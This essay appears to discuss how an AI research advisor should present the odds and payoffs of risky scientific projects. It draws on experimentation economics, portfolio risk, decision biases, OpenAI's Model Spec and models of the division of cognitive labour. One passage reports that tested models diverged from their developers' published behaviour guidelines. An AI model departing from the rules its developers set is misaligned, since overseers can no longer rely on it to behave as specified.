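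Collecting signals usually takes resources. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied how a company should divide a limited number of users among experiments on new ideas. It can run a few large experiments, which detect even slight improvements, or many small ones, which detect only very big improvements. The better choice depends on β, which describes how heavy the tail is. If users are scarce and the average untested idea would do slight harm, many small experiments are better when β is below 3, and a few large ones are better when it is above 3.

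The cut-off at 3 comes from a short argument:

1. A test on *n* users has a noise spread proportional to 1 ÷ √*n*. To avoid being fooled, the company adopts only ideas that score several spreads above zero.
2. It therefore catches nearly all ideas whose true value lies above a threshold *T*, which is also proportional to 1 ÷ √*n*.
3. The expected value of those ideas is the integral of value × density from *T* upward. With a density proportional to 1 ÷ value^(1 + β), the integral is proportional to 1 ÷ *T*^(β − 1), which is the same as *n*^((β − 1)/2).

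If β is 2, the value of a test grows with the square root of *n*. Splitting one test's users among four ideas then gives four tests that are each worth half as much as the original, so the total value doubles. If β is 5, the value grows with the square of *n*, so each of the four tests is worth a sixteenth of the original and the total falls to a quarter. If β is 3, the value is proportional to *n*, and splitting the users doesn't change the total.

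Azevedo and colleagues estimated from about 1,505 experiments at Bing that β lay between 1 and 2, well inside the range that favours many small tests. Bing's engineers were screening out weaker-looking ideas before testing, even though they had found themselves poor at predicting which ideas would work. Testing those ideas too would have allowed about 20% more experiments, and the calculations implied that the gains would rise almost in proportion.

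The economists warned against extending their estimate to other settings, or even to newer software products. Research can also require more setup than a test at Bing. Their model assumes that starting a test takes no time or money, but the biologist might need months to build the equipment for her first useful measurement. If most of the work comes at the start, spreading her time over many ideas could leave her with many half-built experiments. If quick pilots are possible, though, an advisor may help her more by suggesting five of them than by writing a thorough assessment of a single idea.

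### Portfolios and careers

A funder can back many long shots at once, while a scientist has time for only a few. If a funder backs 50 independent projects, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. A scientist who spends two years on each such project can try four in eight years, which gives her only an 11% chance of at least one success. Four safe projects, each with a 60% chance, would give her a 97% chance of at least one success.

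The funder's figure depends heavily on the projects succeeding or failing independently. Suppose all 50 rely on the same assumption about how cells behave, which has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success. Each project still has a 3% chance overall, and the expected number of hits is still 1.5. But the probability of at least one hit falls from 78% to about 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the assumption is false and every project fails. An advisor that assesses projects one at a time would miss this shared risk.

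Public funders usually score proposals one at a time, then work down the ranked list until the money runs out. Some economists think funders would accept more risk if they assessed proposals as a portfolio. Buzzacchi (2022) disagrees in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*. He argues that funders avoid risky proposals because they dislike risk, and that pooling projects doesn't automatically favour the riskier ones, since its effect depends on how the projects' outcomes are correlated.

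A funder that cares only about the expected total should rank projects the same way whether it supports one or fifty, because expected values add up. If the biologist's long shot has an expected value of 1.2 and her safe project 0.6, the long shot is the better choice even if it is the funder's only grant. Funding many projects makes the total more predictable, which matters to a funder that is afraid of having nothing to show. Buzzacchi doubts that public agencies have much reason for that fear, since the public benefits from a discovery regardless of which agency paid for it.

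### Why scientists play safe

Scientists have good reason to fear long shots. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), Gross and Bergstrom model a scientific community that wants its members to work hard and take risks but can see only what they publish. When a project produces nothing, the community can't tell whether the scientist took a worthwhile gamble or did very little work. If it rewarded failure well, scientists would have no reason to make an effort, so it has to reward publication, which pushes them toward projects that are sure to produce a paper.

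The community could offset this by giving enormous rewards for major discoveries, but then scientists' livelihoods would depend on luck, which most people dislike. In the model, scientists set their own reward system and choose a fairly equal one, which protects them from bad luck and leads to more cautious research.

A numerical example shows the size of the loss. Each scientist chooses an effort *e* and a risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of a published result is *r*, so riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. Average output is *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *e* = 1 and *r* = 0.5. Under the rewards that scientists prefer, output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower. A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could get the full 0.25 by changing the rewards, but the scientists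 would be worse off.

The model is deliberately simple, with identical scientists who each attempt one project. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that rewards push risk below its most productive level covers only the case where effort changes the chance of publication and nothing else. In a version where effort also improves the quality of results, they found the same pattern in a numerical example but had no general proof. The model also leaves out very large collaborations, in which colleagues can see how hard everyone works.

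The model's most important feature for an AI advisor is that the scientists already know the odds. They play safe because failure would hurt them, so a more accurate estimate of a long shot's value to science would not change their choice. An advisor that urged them to pursue the long shot anyway would be asking them to risk harm to themselves for everyone else's benefit, and it should at least tell them so.

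If the community could observe scientists' effort, the remedy in the model would be to pay them the same whether or not they succeeded. They would then choose the most productive level of risk, even if nobody could observe the risk itself. A detailed public record of the work behind a failed project might help by making some of that effort visible. Journals that publish null results, or that accept a study before its results are known, help similarly because a scientist can then take a risk and still have a paper at the end.

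### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Critics of expected value have long worried that it can be used to justify anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands ten dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, a large enough number of victims would make paying look like the better choice. A researcher could manipulate an advisor in the same way by claiming that success would be worth a billion ordinary results.

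Karnofsky's normal prior dealt with this because the corrected value of a claim fell toward zero as the claim grew. Heavy tails weaken that protection. If the noise in a claim is again as large as the claim itself, but the prior is a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1, the corrected value levels off at about 0.95, so a claim of a billion gets no more credit than a claim of a thousand. With any heavier tails, the corrected value would grow without limit, and the mugger could succeed by making a large enough claim. An advisor that assumes heavy tails to protect real breakthroughs therefore needs another way to deal with empty claims.

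An advisor that avoids extreme probabilities still has to shrink a long shot's claimed payoff along with its probability. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* warns that giving a debatable, hard-to-assess proposition a probability below one in a million usually signals extreme confidence. This is sensible advice, since the model that produced such a number could easily be wrong. But an advisor that never went below one in a million and took payoffs literally would value the billion-fold claim at no less than 1,000 ordinary results.

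Defenders of hits-based giving can reply that their long shots differ from those in Pascal's mugging because a funder can check a 3% chance against experience. If it backs 200 independent projects with that chance and none succeeds, it should suspect that the estimate was too high, since that would happen only about once in 440 times. Fifty projects at 3% give a 78% chance of at least one success, but at one in a million, the same chance would take about 1.5 million projects. No funder will ever have a record that long, so it could not learn from experience that an advisor's estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

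No sharp line separates the two cases, but an advisor can show a researcher roughly where she stands by working out how valuable her long shot would have to be to match her safe project. At a 3% chance of success, the biologist's long shot would have to be worth 20 ordinary results. Many fields have produced discoveries of that size, and she can compare hers with them. At a one-in-a-million chance, it would have to be worth 600,000 ordinary results. She would need to explain why her project could be worth so much, and how it differs from all the others that researchers once described the same way.

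## The case for giving odds and payoffs without a verdict

The biologist can use a break-even payoff to make her own decision. On one view, an advisor should give its honest estimate of the odds, however low, say separately what success would be worth, and leave the choice to her.

The main reason to leave out a verdict is that the choice depends on things the advisor doesn't know. The advisor may have read far more than the researcher about past attempts, so its estimate of the odds may well be better than hers. But she knows whether her contract ends next year, whether a colleague would lend her equipment, and whether she would still care about the problem after eighteen months of failed experiments. She will also bear much of the loss if the project fails.

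A verdict also assumes a goal that the researcher may not share. An advisor that discourages long shots assumes that people mostly want to avoid failure, while one that encourages long shots assumes that they want to do as much as possible for science. Each assumption will be wrong for some of the people who ask.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave, comes close to this view. The October 2025 version forbids a model to steer users toward an agenda of its own, and counts hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints as kinds of steering. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The approved reply says that only the user can decide, then asks when things started to change. OpenAI marks a reply that simply says yes as a violation.

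Under the same rules, a model should not, by default, withhold information that would materially change someone's understanding or tell white lies to make people feel better. When users ask for criticism, OpenAI wants the model to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise". A model that estimates that the biologist's project has a 3% chance of success should therefore tell her so.

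OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. The same reasoning counts against an advisor that quietly nudges users toward long shots because science needs more of them.

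The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty in everyday language and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This default suits research advice less well, because "this probably won't work" could describe either a 3% chance or a 40% chance. If success is worth 10 ordinary results, the expected value is 0.3 at 3% and 4 at 40%, and the biologist's safe project, at 0.6, lies between them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not list this default among the changes made to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. A researcher can get around the default by asking for a number, and a company that builds a research advisor on these models can instruct them to give one every time.

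The other default is that a model should give each view on a disputed topic attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This keeps fringe theories from getting equal time on settled questions, but for a long shot that most experts doubt, it could produce a page of objections and one sentence on why the idea might be right. OpenAI also asks for the strongest argument for each position, which is more useful to the biologist because she has probably heard the objections already.

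Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts. It focused on cases where one company had written the guidelines and built both the model and the AI judge that graded the answers, and even there it found significant and consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. Those models are now old. OpenAI has since reported broad improvement in its own tests, but acknowledges that its current models still fall short.

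### Bold forecasts and timid choices

People may make bad decisions even when they have accurate odds. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo trace two opposite errors to the habit of treating every problem as unique. When people forecast, they imagine the steps of their own plan and neglect how similar plans have turned out, so they expect too much. When they choose, they look at each risk alone and forget that gains and losses would partly cancel out over many such choices, so they are too cautious.

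Because the two errors push in opposite directions, correcting only one can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the biologist thinks her long shot has a 20% chance when the right figure is 3%, and she dislikes failure so much that she will take it only if its expected value is at least four times that of her safe project. The safe project is worth 0.6, so she demands 2.4. The smallest payoff she will accept is the expected value she demands divided by the chance she believes in.

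| What the advisor corrects | Chance she believes in | Expected value she demands | Smallest payoff she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 2.4 | 12 |
| Her forecast only | 3% | 2.4 | 80 |
| Her caution only | 20% | 0.6 | 3 |
| Both | 3% | 0.6 | 20 |

Without an advisor, she makes a fairly small mistake: she takes long shots with payoffs between 12 and 20 that she should decline. After the advisor corrects her forecast, she turns down every long shot with a payoff between 20 and 80, including her own, which is worth 40. An advisor that only urged her to be bolder would also do harm, because she would then accept payoffs as low as 3.

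The economist Gregory Besharov argues in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* (2004) that correcting all of people's known biases may not help them if they also have biases nobody has noticed. His opening example is a friend who keeps overestimating his chances in exams and business ventures. Teaching him to be less optimistic could leave him worse off if his optimism was making up for some other fault. When correcting a bias takes substantial effort, it may be best to leave it in place.

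An advisor should still correct researchers' inflated hopes. The two errors in the table nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen. If the biologist had put her chances at 60%, she would have accepted a payoff of just 4. If she had instead demanded ten times the value of the safe project, she would have refused anything below 30. An inflated forecast also misleads her in other decisions, such as whether to hire a student for the project or what to promise a funder.

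An advisor should deal with both errors, though it can't treat them in the same way. It can check a forecast against past projects, but it has no similar way to check her caution, because demanding four times the value may be an overreaction to failure or a sensible response to the prospect of losing her laboratory. The scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's model knew the odds and still played safe, with good reason. An advisor can, however, remove the part of her caution that comes from misunderstanding the risk, and experiments on gambling suggest that this part can be large.

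### Showing people the whole gamble

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson reported offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, calculate that he would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of losing money overall on the hundred bets. They think he should have taken the single bet too, since he would face thousands of small risks in his life and could have treated this bet as one of them.

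Simply telling people that a bet will repeat has mixed effects. Rabin and Bazerman describe a study in which the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked three groups about Samuelson's bet. Among evening business students, 64% would take one bet and 75% would take a hundred. Among coffee shop visitors, acceptance rose from 43% to 66%, but among undergraduates it fell from 77% to 50%.

Benartzi and Thaler then offered undergraduates a set of 150 gambles for real money. The whole set would bring in $6 on average and had only a 1 in 300 chance of losing money, but just 49% accepted. Participants estimated that chance at about 1 in 4. When the researchers showed them the possible results as a picture, 90% accepted.

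Showing separate decisions together can help in a similar way. Amos Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices on one sheet of paper:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the first choice, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Together, those two popular answers give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers give the same odds of gaining $250 or losing $750, which is better either way. When Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker added up the options for people in a later experiment with smaller stakes, nobody picked the worse combination.

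A scientist could easily make the same kind of mistake by choosing the safest new project while spending another six months trying to rescue a failing one. If the biologist has a failing project, an advisor could show her both decisions together, since the time she would spend on the rescue might be enough to find out whether the long shot is promising.

These experiments support long shots less than they may seem to. Benartzi and Thaler's picture showed people that they would almost certainly come out ahead. An equally accurate picture of the biologist's project would show 97 failures and three successes, which might well discourage her. She also has time for only a few two-year projects, so she can't count on her successes making up for her failures. Rabin and Bazerman make an exception for life-changing losses, which they think are sensible to pay to avoid, and losing a career in science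 is surely one of those. Their argument applies better to small risks that she can take often, such as pilot experiments.

The jump from 49% to 90% is also a problem for anyone who wants a neutral advisor, because the odds were the same both times. An advisor has to present the odds in some form and order, and the form will influence the choice. A reasonable test of a form is whether it gives people more accurate beliefs. The picture probably passes, since people had overestimated the chance of losing by a factor of about 75.

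### How inventors responded to advice to stop

In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza surveyed independent inventors whose assessors had advised them to give up. They describe this advice as highly diagnostic, meaning that it was a good guide to a project's prospects. Afterwards, 29% of the inventors kept spending money on their inventions and 51% kept spending time. This is some evidence against the objection that odds alone are too gentle and that people with hopeless projects need a clear instruction to stop.

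Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice. Past spending also mattered, and an inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Inventors' overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a 2004 thesis on inventors who had consulted a Canadian agency, Adomdza found that an illusion of control also played a part. The more time inventors had already spent, the more they discounted the advice.

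Carrying on may have been reasonable, because an invention with poor odds can still be worth pursuing if success would pay well enough and the next step is cheap. The link between past spending and carrying on looks more like an error, since money already spent can't improve an invention's prospects. But the link could also have an innocent explanation. An inventor who has spent $10,000 may be richer than one who has spent $500, or may be working on a kind of product that costs more at every stage.

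All these inventors had received a verdict, so the results can't show whether the odds alone would have stopped more or fewer of them. They do show that a verdict often fails to end a project, even when it comes from experts with a good record. They also suggest that timing matters. The biologist has not yet spent anything on her long shot, so advice may influence her more now than in a year, and a mistaken "don't bother" would do more damage. If she goes ahead, an advisor can help her decide which result would make her stop, before she has two years of work to defend.

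### The parts of a useful answer

Suppose the biologist suspects that a protein in the blood of hibernating squirrels keeps nerve cells alive, and wants to know whether it would protect mice with a nerve disease. The project would take two years. The figures below are invented.

Her advisor should first name the reference class behind its estimate, so that she can challenge it. For example, it could tell her, "About 3%, because two of 70 similar attempts succeeded."

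The advisor next gives separate odds for each kind of risk, as in Franzoni and Stephan's questions for reviewers. The biologist might have a 30% chance of making the protein in a stable form and, if she manages that, a 10% chance of finding that it protects the mice, for a 3% chance overall. The same total could come from a method that is sure to work and an effect with a 3% chance of being real, or from a real effect and a method with a 3% chance of working. If the method is the doubtful part, she might look for a collaborator who is good at making proteins or wait for better tools, but neither would help if the doubtful part is the effect.

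The split also distinguishes two kinds of failure. She has a 70% chance of never making a usable protein, in which case she learns little. She has a 27% chance (0.3 × 0.9) of making it and finding no effect, a clear negative result that could save other laboratories from running the same experiment. If she can publish that result, her chance of ending up with nothing to publish falls from 97% to 70%.

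An advisor that lists several mutually exclusive outcomes should check that their probabilities don't add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, it could make any project look good by adding interesting by-products and giving each a generous probability. In *Opposing biases*, Collins quotes a passage about expert forecasters, some of whom were so open to alternative scenarios that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes totaled well over 100%. Here, the probabilities are 3% for success, 27% for a clear negative and 70% for a failed method, which total 100%.

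An advisor should give the payoff alongside the odds, because either is misleading alone. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* describes a saleswoman who was offering insurance on home telephone wiring. When the customer asked how likely he was to need it, she didn't know, but she assured him that people who needed repairs were very glad to have it. Someone promoting a long shot can mislead in the same way by describing the discovery in detail and never mentioning its chances. An advisor that gives only the 3% odds leaves out the payoff. It should also say where the payoff figure came from and give the break-even figure, which is 20 for this project.

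#### The cheapest early test

The most useful part of the advisor's answer may be a suggested experiment that could end the project early. In his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the parts of a project that give the most information per unit of time. People often start with the easiest part instead, which feels like progress but seldom tells them whether the project will work.

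In a simple case, there is an exact rule. Suppose steps A and B must both succeed, and the researcher stops as soon as one fails. Let *t* be the time a step takes and *f* its chance of failing. Doing A first takes, on average,

*t*_A + (1 − *f*_A) × *t*_B

and doing B first takes

*t*_B + (1 − *f*_B) × *t*_A

The first total is smaller when *f*_A ÷ *t*_A is larger than *f*_B ÷ *t*_B, so she should start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per month.

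The biologist could spend a month adding squirrel blood to nerve cells in a dish. Suppose the cells would survive better 90% of the time if the protein protects nerves, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Since she thinks there is a 10% chance that the protein protects nerves, the test has a 27% chance of a good result (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2).

| Step | Months | Chance of failure | Chance of failure per month |
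|---|---|---|---|
| Test blood on cells in a dish | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Make a stable form of the protein | 4 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Breed the mice | 6 | About 0 | About 0 |

The three steps take 2.6 months on average in this order, because she usually stops early, and about 10 months in the reverse order. Breeding the mice first would be natural for someone who knows how to do it, but she would learn almost nothing from it.

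A good result in the dish raises the chance that the protein works from 10% to a third, and the project's overall chance of success from 3% to 10%. A bad result lowers the overall chance to about 0.4%. If the protein does work, there is still a one in ten chance that the test gives a bad result and she abandons it.

The test can still change the decision, because a long shot that isn't worth two years may well be worth a month. If success is worth only 10 ordinary results, committing two years to the long shot has an expected value of 0.3, half that of the safe project. But she could run the test first, then continue if the result is good and switch to the safe project if it isn't. The expected value of that plan is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.71, before subtracting the value of the month spent on the test. At the safe project's rate of return, a month is worth only about 0.025, so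 testing first is still better than starting the safe project immediately.

#### What the researcher can afford to lose

The advisor has to end its answer by asking the biologist how badly a failure would hurt her, because only she knows. Her reply may also lead to a different plan, such as doing the dish test alongside the safe project, or splitting the long shot with another laboratory so that neither lab depends on it. An advisor that assumes the risk is too great for her won't get to the point of suggesting these options.

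### Two replies with the same odds

Both of the following replies are honest about the 3%. The first discourages her:

> This is a creative idea, but projects like it rarely succeed, and I'd put your chances at about 3%. The protein will be hard to make in a stable form, and most proteins that protect one species do nothing for another. You could easily spend two years on this and have nothing to publish, which would be a serious setback at this point in your career. I suggest building on your earlier work on stress in nerve cells.

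The second informs her:

> I put your chances at about 3%, so success would have to be worth about 20 ordinary results to match your safe project. You estimated 40. I can't confirm that, but you could compare it with what similar discoveries have led to. My 3% comes from 70 attempts to show that a protective protein from one species works in another, two of which succeeded. You may know of reasons why yours is different. I think you have about a 30% chance of making a stable form of the protein, though you know that work better than I do. If you make it, I would give it about a 10% chance of protecting the mice. If it doesn't protect them, you will still have a clear negative result, but if you can't make it at all, you will probably learn little. You could find out a lot in a month by testing squirrel blood on nerve cells in a dish. A good result would raise your chances to about 10%, and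 a bad one would cut them to less than 0.5%. How would you manage if you had no main result after two years? I can help you plan the test, the safe project or both.

The first reply doesn't mention what success would be worth. The second gives the break-even payoff in the same sentence as the odds, so a reader who stops there still has both. It also treats her figure of 40 as a claim to check, because repeating it without comment could imply that the advisor agrees.

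The first advisor's statement that "projects like it rarely succeed" gives the biologist nothing to dispute. If she knows that the 70 attempts were badly done, she can tell the second advisor and get a better estimate. Both replies mention the two risks, but the first presents them only as reasons to worry. The second gives a separate number for each, so she can see that she knows more than the advisor about one of them.

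The first advisor correctly warns that she could have nothing to publish, but ignores the 27% chance of a useful negative result. The advisor also treats the decision as a choice between committing two years and not trying the project at all. The month-long test is probably the most important difference between the replies, because it lets her act on her curiosity without risking her career.

The first reply assumes something about her career that the second asks about. It also offers help with only one option, which pushes her more than it seems to, because a tired researcher may simply accept the outline offered. Although none of its sentences is false, the reply steers her through what it emphasises and omits, a kind of steering OpenAI tells its models to avoid.

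The second reply is not perfectly neutral either. It encourages her to run the test, and its length may put off people who wanted a quick answer. Encouraging the test is easy to defend, because someone who expects the project to fail and someone who hopes it will succeed should both want to spend a month finding out. It is unclear whether researchers would make better choices after reading the reply. The gambling experiments show that a clearer presentation can change decisions, but their participants were not choosing how to spend two years.

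### When the researcher asks for a verdict

The biologist may still ask what the advisor would do. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful, and it could let the advisor avoid ever being wrong. OpenAI has described its aim as helping users to make their own best decisions, and some people decide better when they have a definite opinion to argue with. The advisor can give a conditional answer: "If you trust the figure of 40 and mainly want to contribute as much as you can to science, I would choose the long shot. If you need a paper within two years to keep your job, I would choose the safe project. In either case, I would do the dish test first." This answer commits the advisor to a view and lets the biologist see which assumption would change it.

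Some ideas need a plainer answer than odds and payoffs. If a proposal depends on a measurement that hundreds of laboratories have contradicted, setting out its odds and payoffs would make it look more respectable than it is. OpenAI warns its models against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. But a confident advisor may put too many ideas in this category. One safeguard is to require the advisor to name the specific fact that rules the idea out, such as a violation of the conservation of energy, rather than just saying that experts are sceptical.

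The most serious weakness of this approach is that it leaves the decision to a researcher who bears most of the harm if the project fails but receives only a small part of the benefit if it succeeds. If the squirrel protein worked, most of its value would go to patients and other scientists. A thousand researchers could each receive accurate odds and sensibly choose the safe project for their own circumstances, and their field would have no long shots.

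## The case for judging advice by its effect on a whole field

People could judge an advisor both by how well its advice serves each person who asks and by how that advice divides a field's effort, so that the field isn't left without long shots.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers want to solve the same problem, and there are two ways to attack it. Approach A has a 60% chance of being viable and approach B has a 20% chance, independently of each other. Each person working on a viable approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem, so the probability that at least one of *n* people on it succeeds is 1 − 0.7^*n*.

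Each researcher asks an advisor which approach is more likely to work, and the correct answer is A. She has an 18% chance of solving the problem herself if she works on A (0.6 × 0.3), compared with 6% on B. If all ten researchers take this advice, the chance that at least one of them solves the problem is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 58%. If eight work on A and two on B, the chance is about 61%.

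| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 60.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 61.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 61.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 19.4% |

The tenth person on A adds little because, if A is viable, the other nine have a 96% chance of solving the problem. She raises the field's chance by 0.7 percentage points if she works on A and by 2.5 points if she works on B, where she helps if A is a dead end.

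The gain from dividing the work is small here, and it can disappear. With six researchers or fewer, all of them should work on A. With ten, all should work on A if B's chance of being viable is below about 6%. An advisor that shrank its estimate of B's chance from 20% to 5% would therefore change which division of labour looks best, so it matters to the whole field whether the correction is right.

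### The division of cognitive labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave this problem its standard form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by using X-ray images or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives each chemist better odds, so every chemist uses it, and they still have not found the structure.

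In the simplest version of the model, *n* people using method *i* succeed with probability *p*_i × (1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p*_i is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If there are *N* people and at most one method can succeed, the best number to put on the better method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

Dividing the work is worthwhile when ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This happens when the field is large, extra people help quickly or the two methods are fairly close in promise. The ten researchers fit this model with *k* at about 0.36, and the formula would put six or seven of them on A. The true best number is slightly higher, at seven or eight, because A and B can both be viable, which sometimes makes work on B redundant.

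Kitcher also considered a simple solution to the puzzle, which was to separate believing a theory from pursuing it. A geologist in the 1930s could have thought continental drift improbable and still worked on it. But he pointed out that a scientist who cares only about reaching the truth herself has no reason to pursue the theory she thinks is probably false. Pursuing it becomes rational when she sees herself as one member of a community. An advisor that gives a scientist the odds and then asks only about her own goals will miss this reason unless she raises it.

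#### Prizes and priority

Selfish scientists may divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose a prize goes to whoever solves the problem, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. With ten people on A, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize. One person would move to B, because she would have a 6% chance there alone. Nobody would follow her, because two people on B would have only a 5.1% chance each. That leaves nine on A and one on B, which is better for the field than ten on A.

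This result depends on Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. If both can succeed, and a coin toss then decides who gets the single prize, the lone researcher's chance of winning on B falls to 4.3% and she stays on A. Greed can help divide the work, but a small change in the rules may remove the effect.

Science has a real rule of this kind, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes to society's benefit. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little to the first. An advisor could apply the same idea by telling a researcher her chance of being the first to succeed on A, which is 5.8%, instead of her chance of succeeding at all, which is 18%. Both figures are accurate, but the lower one accounts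 for the other researchers working on A.

Some approaches also need a critical mass of people before they produce anything. Kitcher noted that a researcher who switches alone to a neglected method of this kind achieves nothing, while a laboratory head who moves a whole group to it can make it worthwhile. An advisor that persuaded scattered individuals to try the approach one at a time would waste their effort, and it would do better to help them find one another.

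### The benefit of temporary disagreement

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities that have to learn them by doing the work. In his simulations, each scientist repeatedly uses the method she currently thinks is better, observes how often it succeeds, and updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon the method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

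In Zollman's simulations, scientists who saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than scientists who saw everyone's. Stubbornness also helped, because scientists who were slow to change their minds kept testing an unpopular method. But when scientists were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many communities failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that disagreement is useful for a time and should then end.

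His historical example is the stomach ulcer. Bacteria and excess acid were both serious explanations until 1954, when Palmer's study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most scientists dropped the bacterial explanation for about two decades, and the Greek authorities fined a doctor who went on treating ulcers with antibiotics. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria cause most ulcers.

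An AI advisor that has read every paper and gives everyone the same summary connects a field very tightly. In 1955 it would probably have cited Palmer to anyone who asked about stomach bacteria. Each answer would have been a fair reading of the evidence, but together the answers would have helped steer researchers away from the right explanation.

But these simulations are a weak basis for telling scientists less. In Zollman's main comparison, the two methods succeeded 50% and 49.9% of the time, so the better one was extremely hard to identify. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that restricting communication helps mainly with difficult problems like this one, and that it greatly slows communities down. When one method is clearly better, almost every community finds it, and restricting communication only delays them. Researchers seldom know in advance which kind of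 problem they have.

#### Good methods that fail in groups

Other results show that a rule that works for one researcher can fail when everyone follows it. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks judged a method by whether a scientist who uses it will, in the long run, almost always choose the best available line of work. They proved that some methods pass this test for a scientist working alone but fail it in a group, and that others pass it only in a group.

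One method that fails in a group is for researchers to experiment less as their colleagues' results accumulate. A researcher using this method alone tries unpromising theories often enough to find the best one, but in a group everyone cuts back too early and they can all get stuck on a worse theory. An advisor that pools everyone's results could have this effect if it made each user feel that enough exploring had already been done.

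A researcher can have a favourite theory, return to it now and then, and otherwise use whichever theory has worked best so far. This method works only in groups, because a researcher working alone may stay with a bad favourite forever. In a connected community where every theory has such an advocate, someone keeps testing the best theory and the results spread to the others.

Individual and group rationality are only partly separate. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues showed that if every scientist's method would find the best line of work regardless of what her colleagues did, a group of such scientists would find it too. Their results also concern the infinite long run, so a community that took 300 years to reach the truth would meet their standard.

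Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of accounts that credit a real group's success to its members' irrationality. They think at least one standard example makes more sense as a problem of cooperation. The same could be said of the researcher who works on B because the field needs somebody there. She understands the odds and is doing her colleagues a favour, so she may reasonably want something in return.

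### One advisor for many laboratories

A shared advisor can harm a field even if it is as accurate as the separate advisors it replaces. Suppose ten laboratories are considering the same unusual idea, and each consults its own advisor, which has a 90% chance of rejecting the idea. If the advisors' judgments are independent, the chance that all ten laboratories drop the idea is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If all ten consult one shared advisor, that chance is 90%.

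On average, one laboratory tries the idea in both cases. Usually no more than two try it when they have separate advisors, while with a shared advisor nearly always none do and occasionally all ten do. If the idea is good and each laboratory that tries it has a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds 26% of the time with separate advisors and 10% of the time with a shared one. If the idea is worthless, both arrangements waste the same amount of work on average.

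Even if the laboratories used ten different products, the advisors' judgments might not be independent, because companies may train the products on much the same papers. If the advisors gave one common answer half the time and independent answers the other half, all ten laboratories would drop the idea about 62% of the time.

#### The hiring model

Computer scientists call reliance on one system **algorithmic monoculture**, by analogy with planting a single crop. The usual worry is a rare disaster, like a disease that kills the whole harvest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can also make ordinary decisions worse.

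In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if they both used their private rankings.

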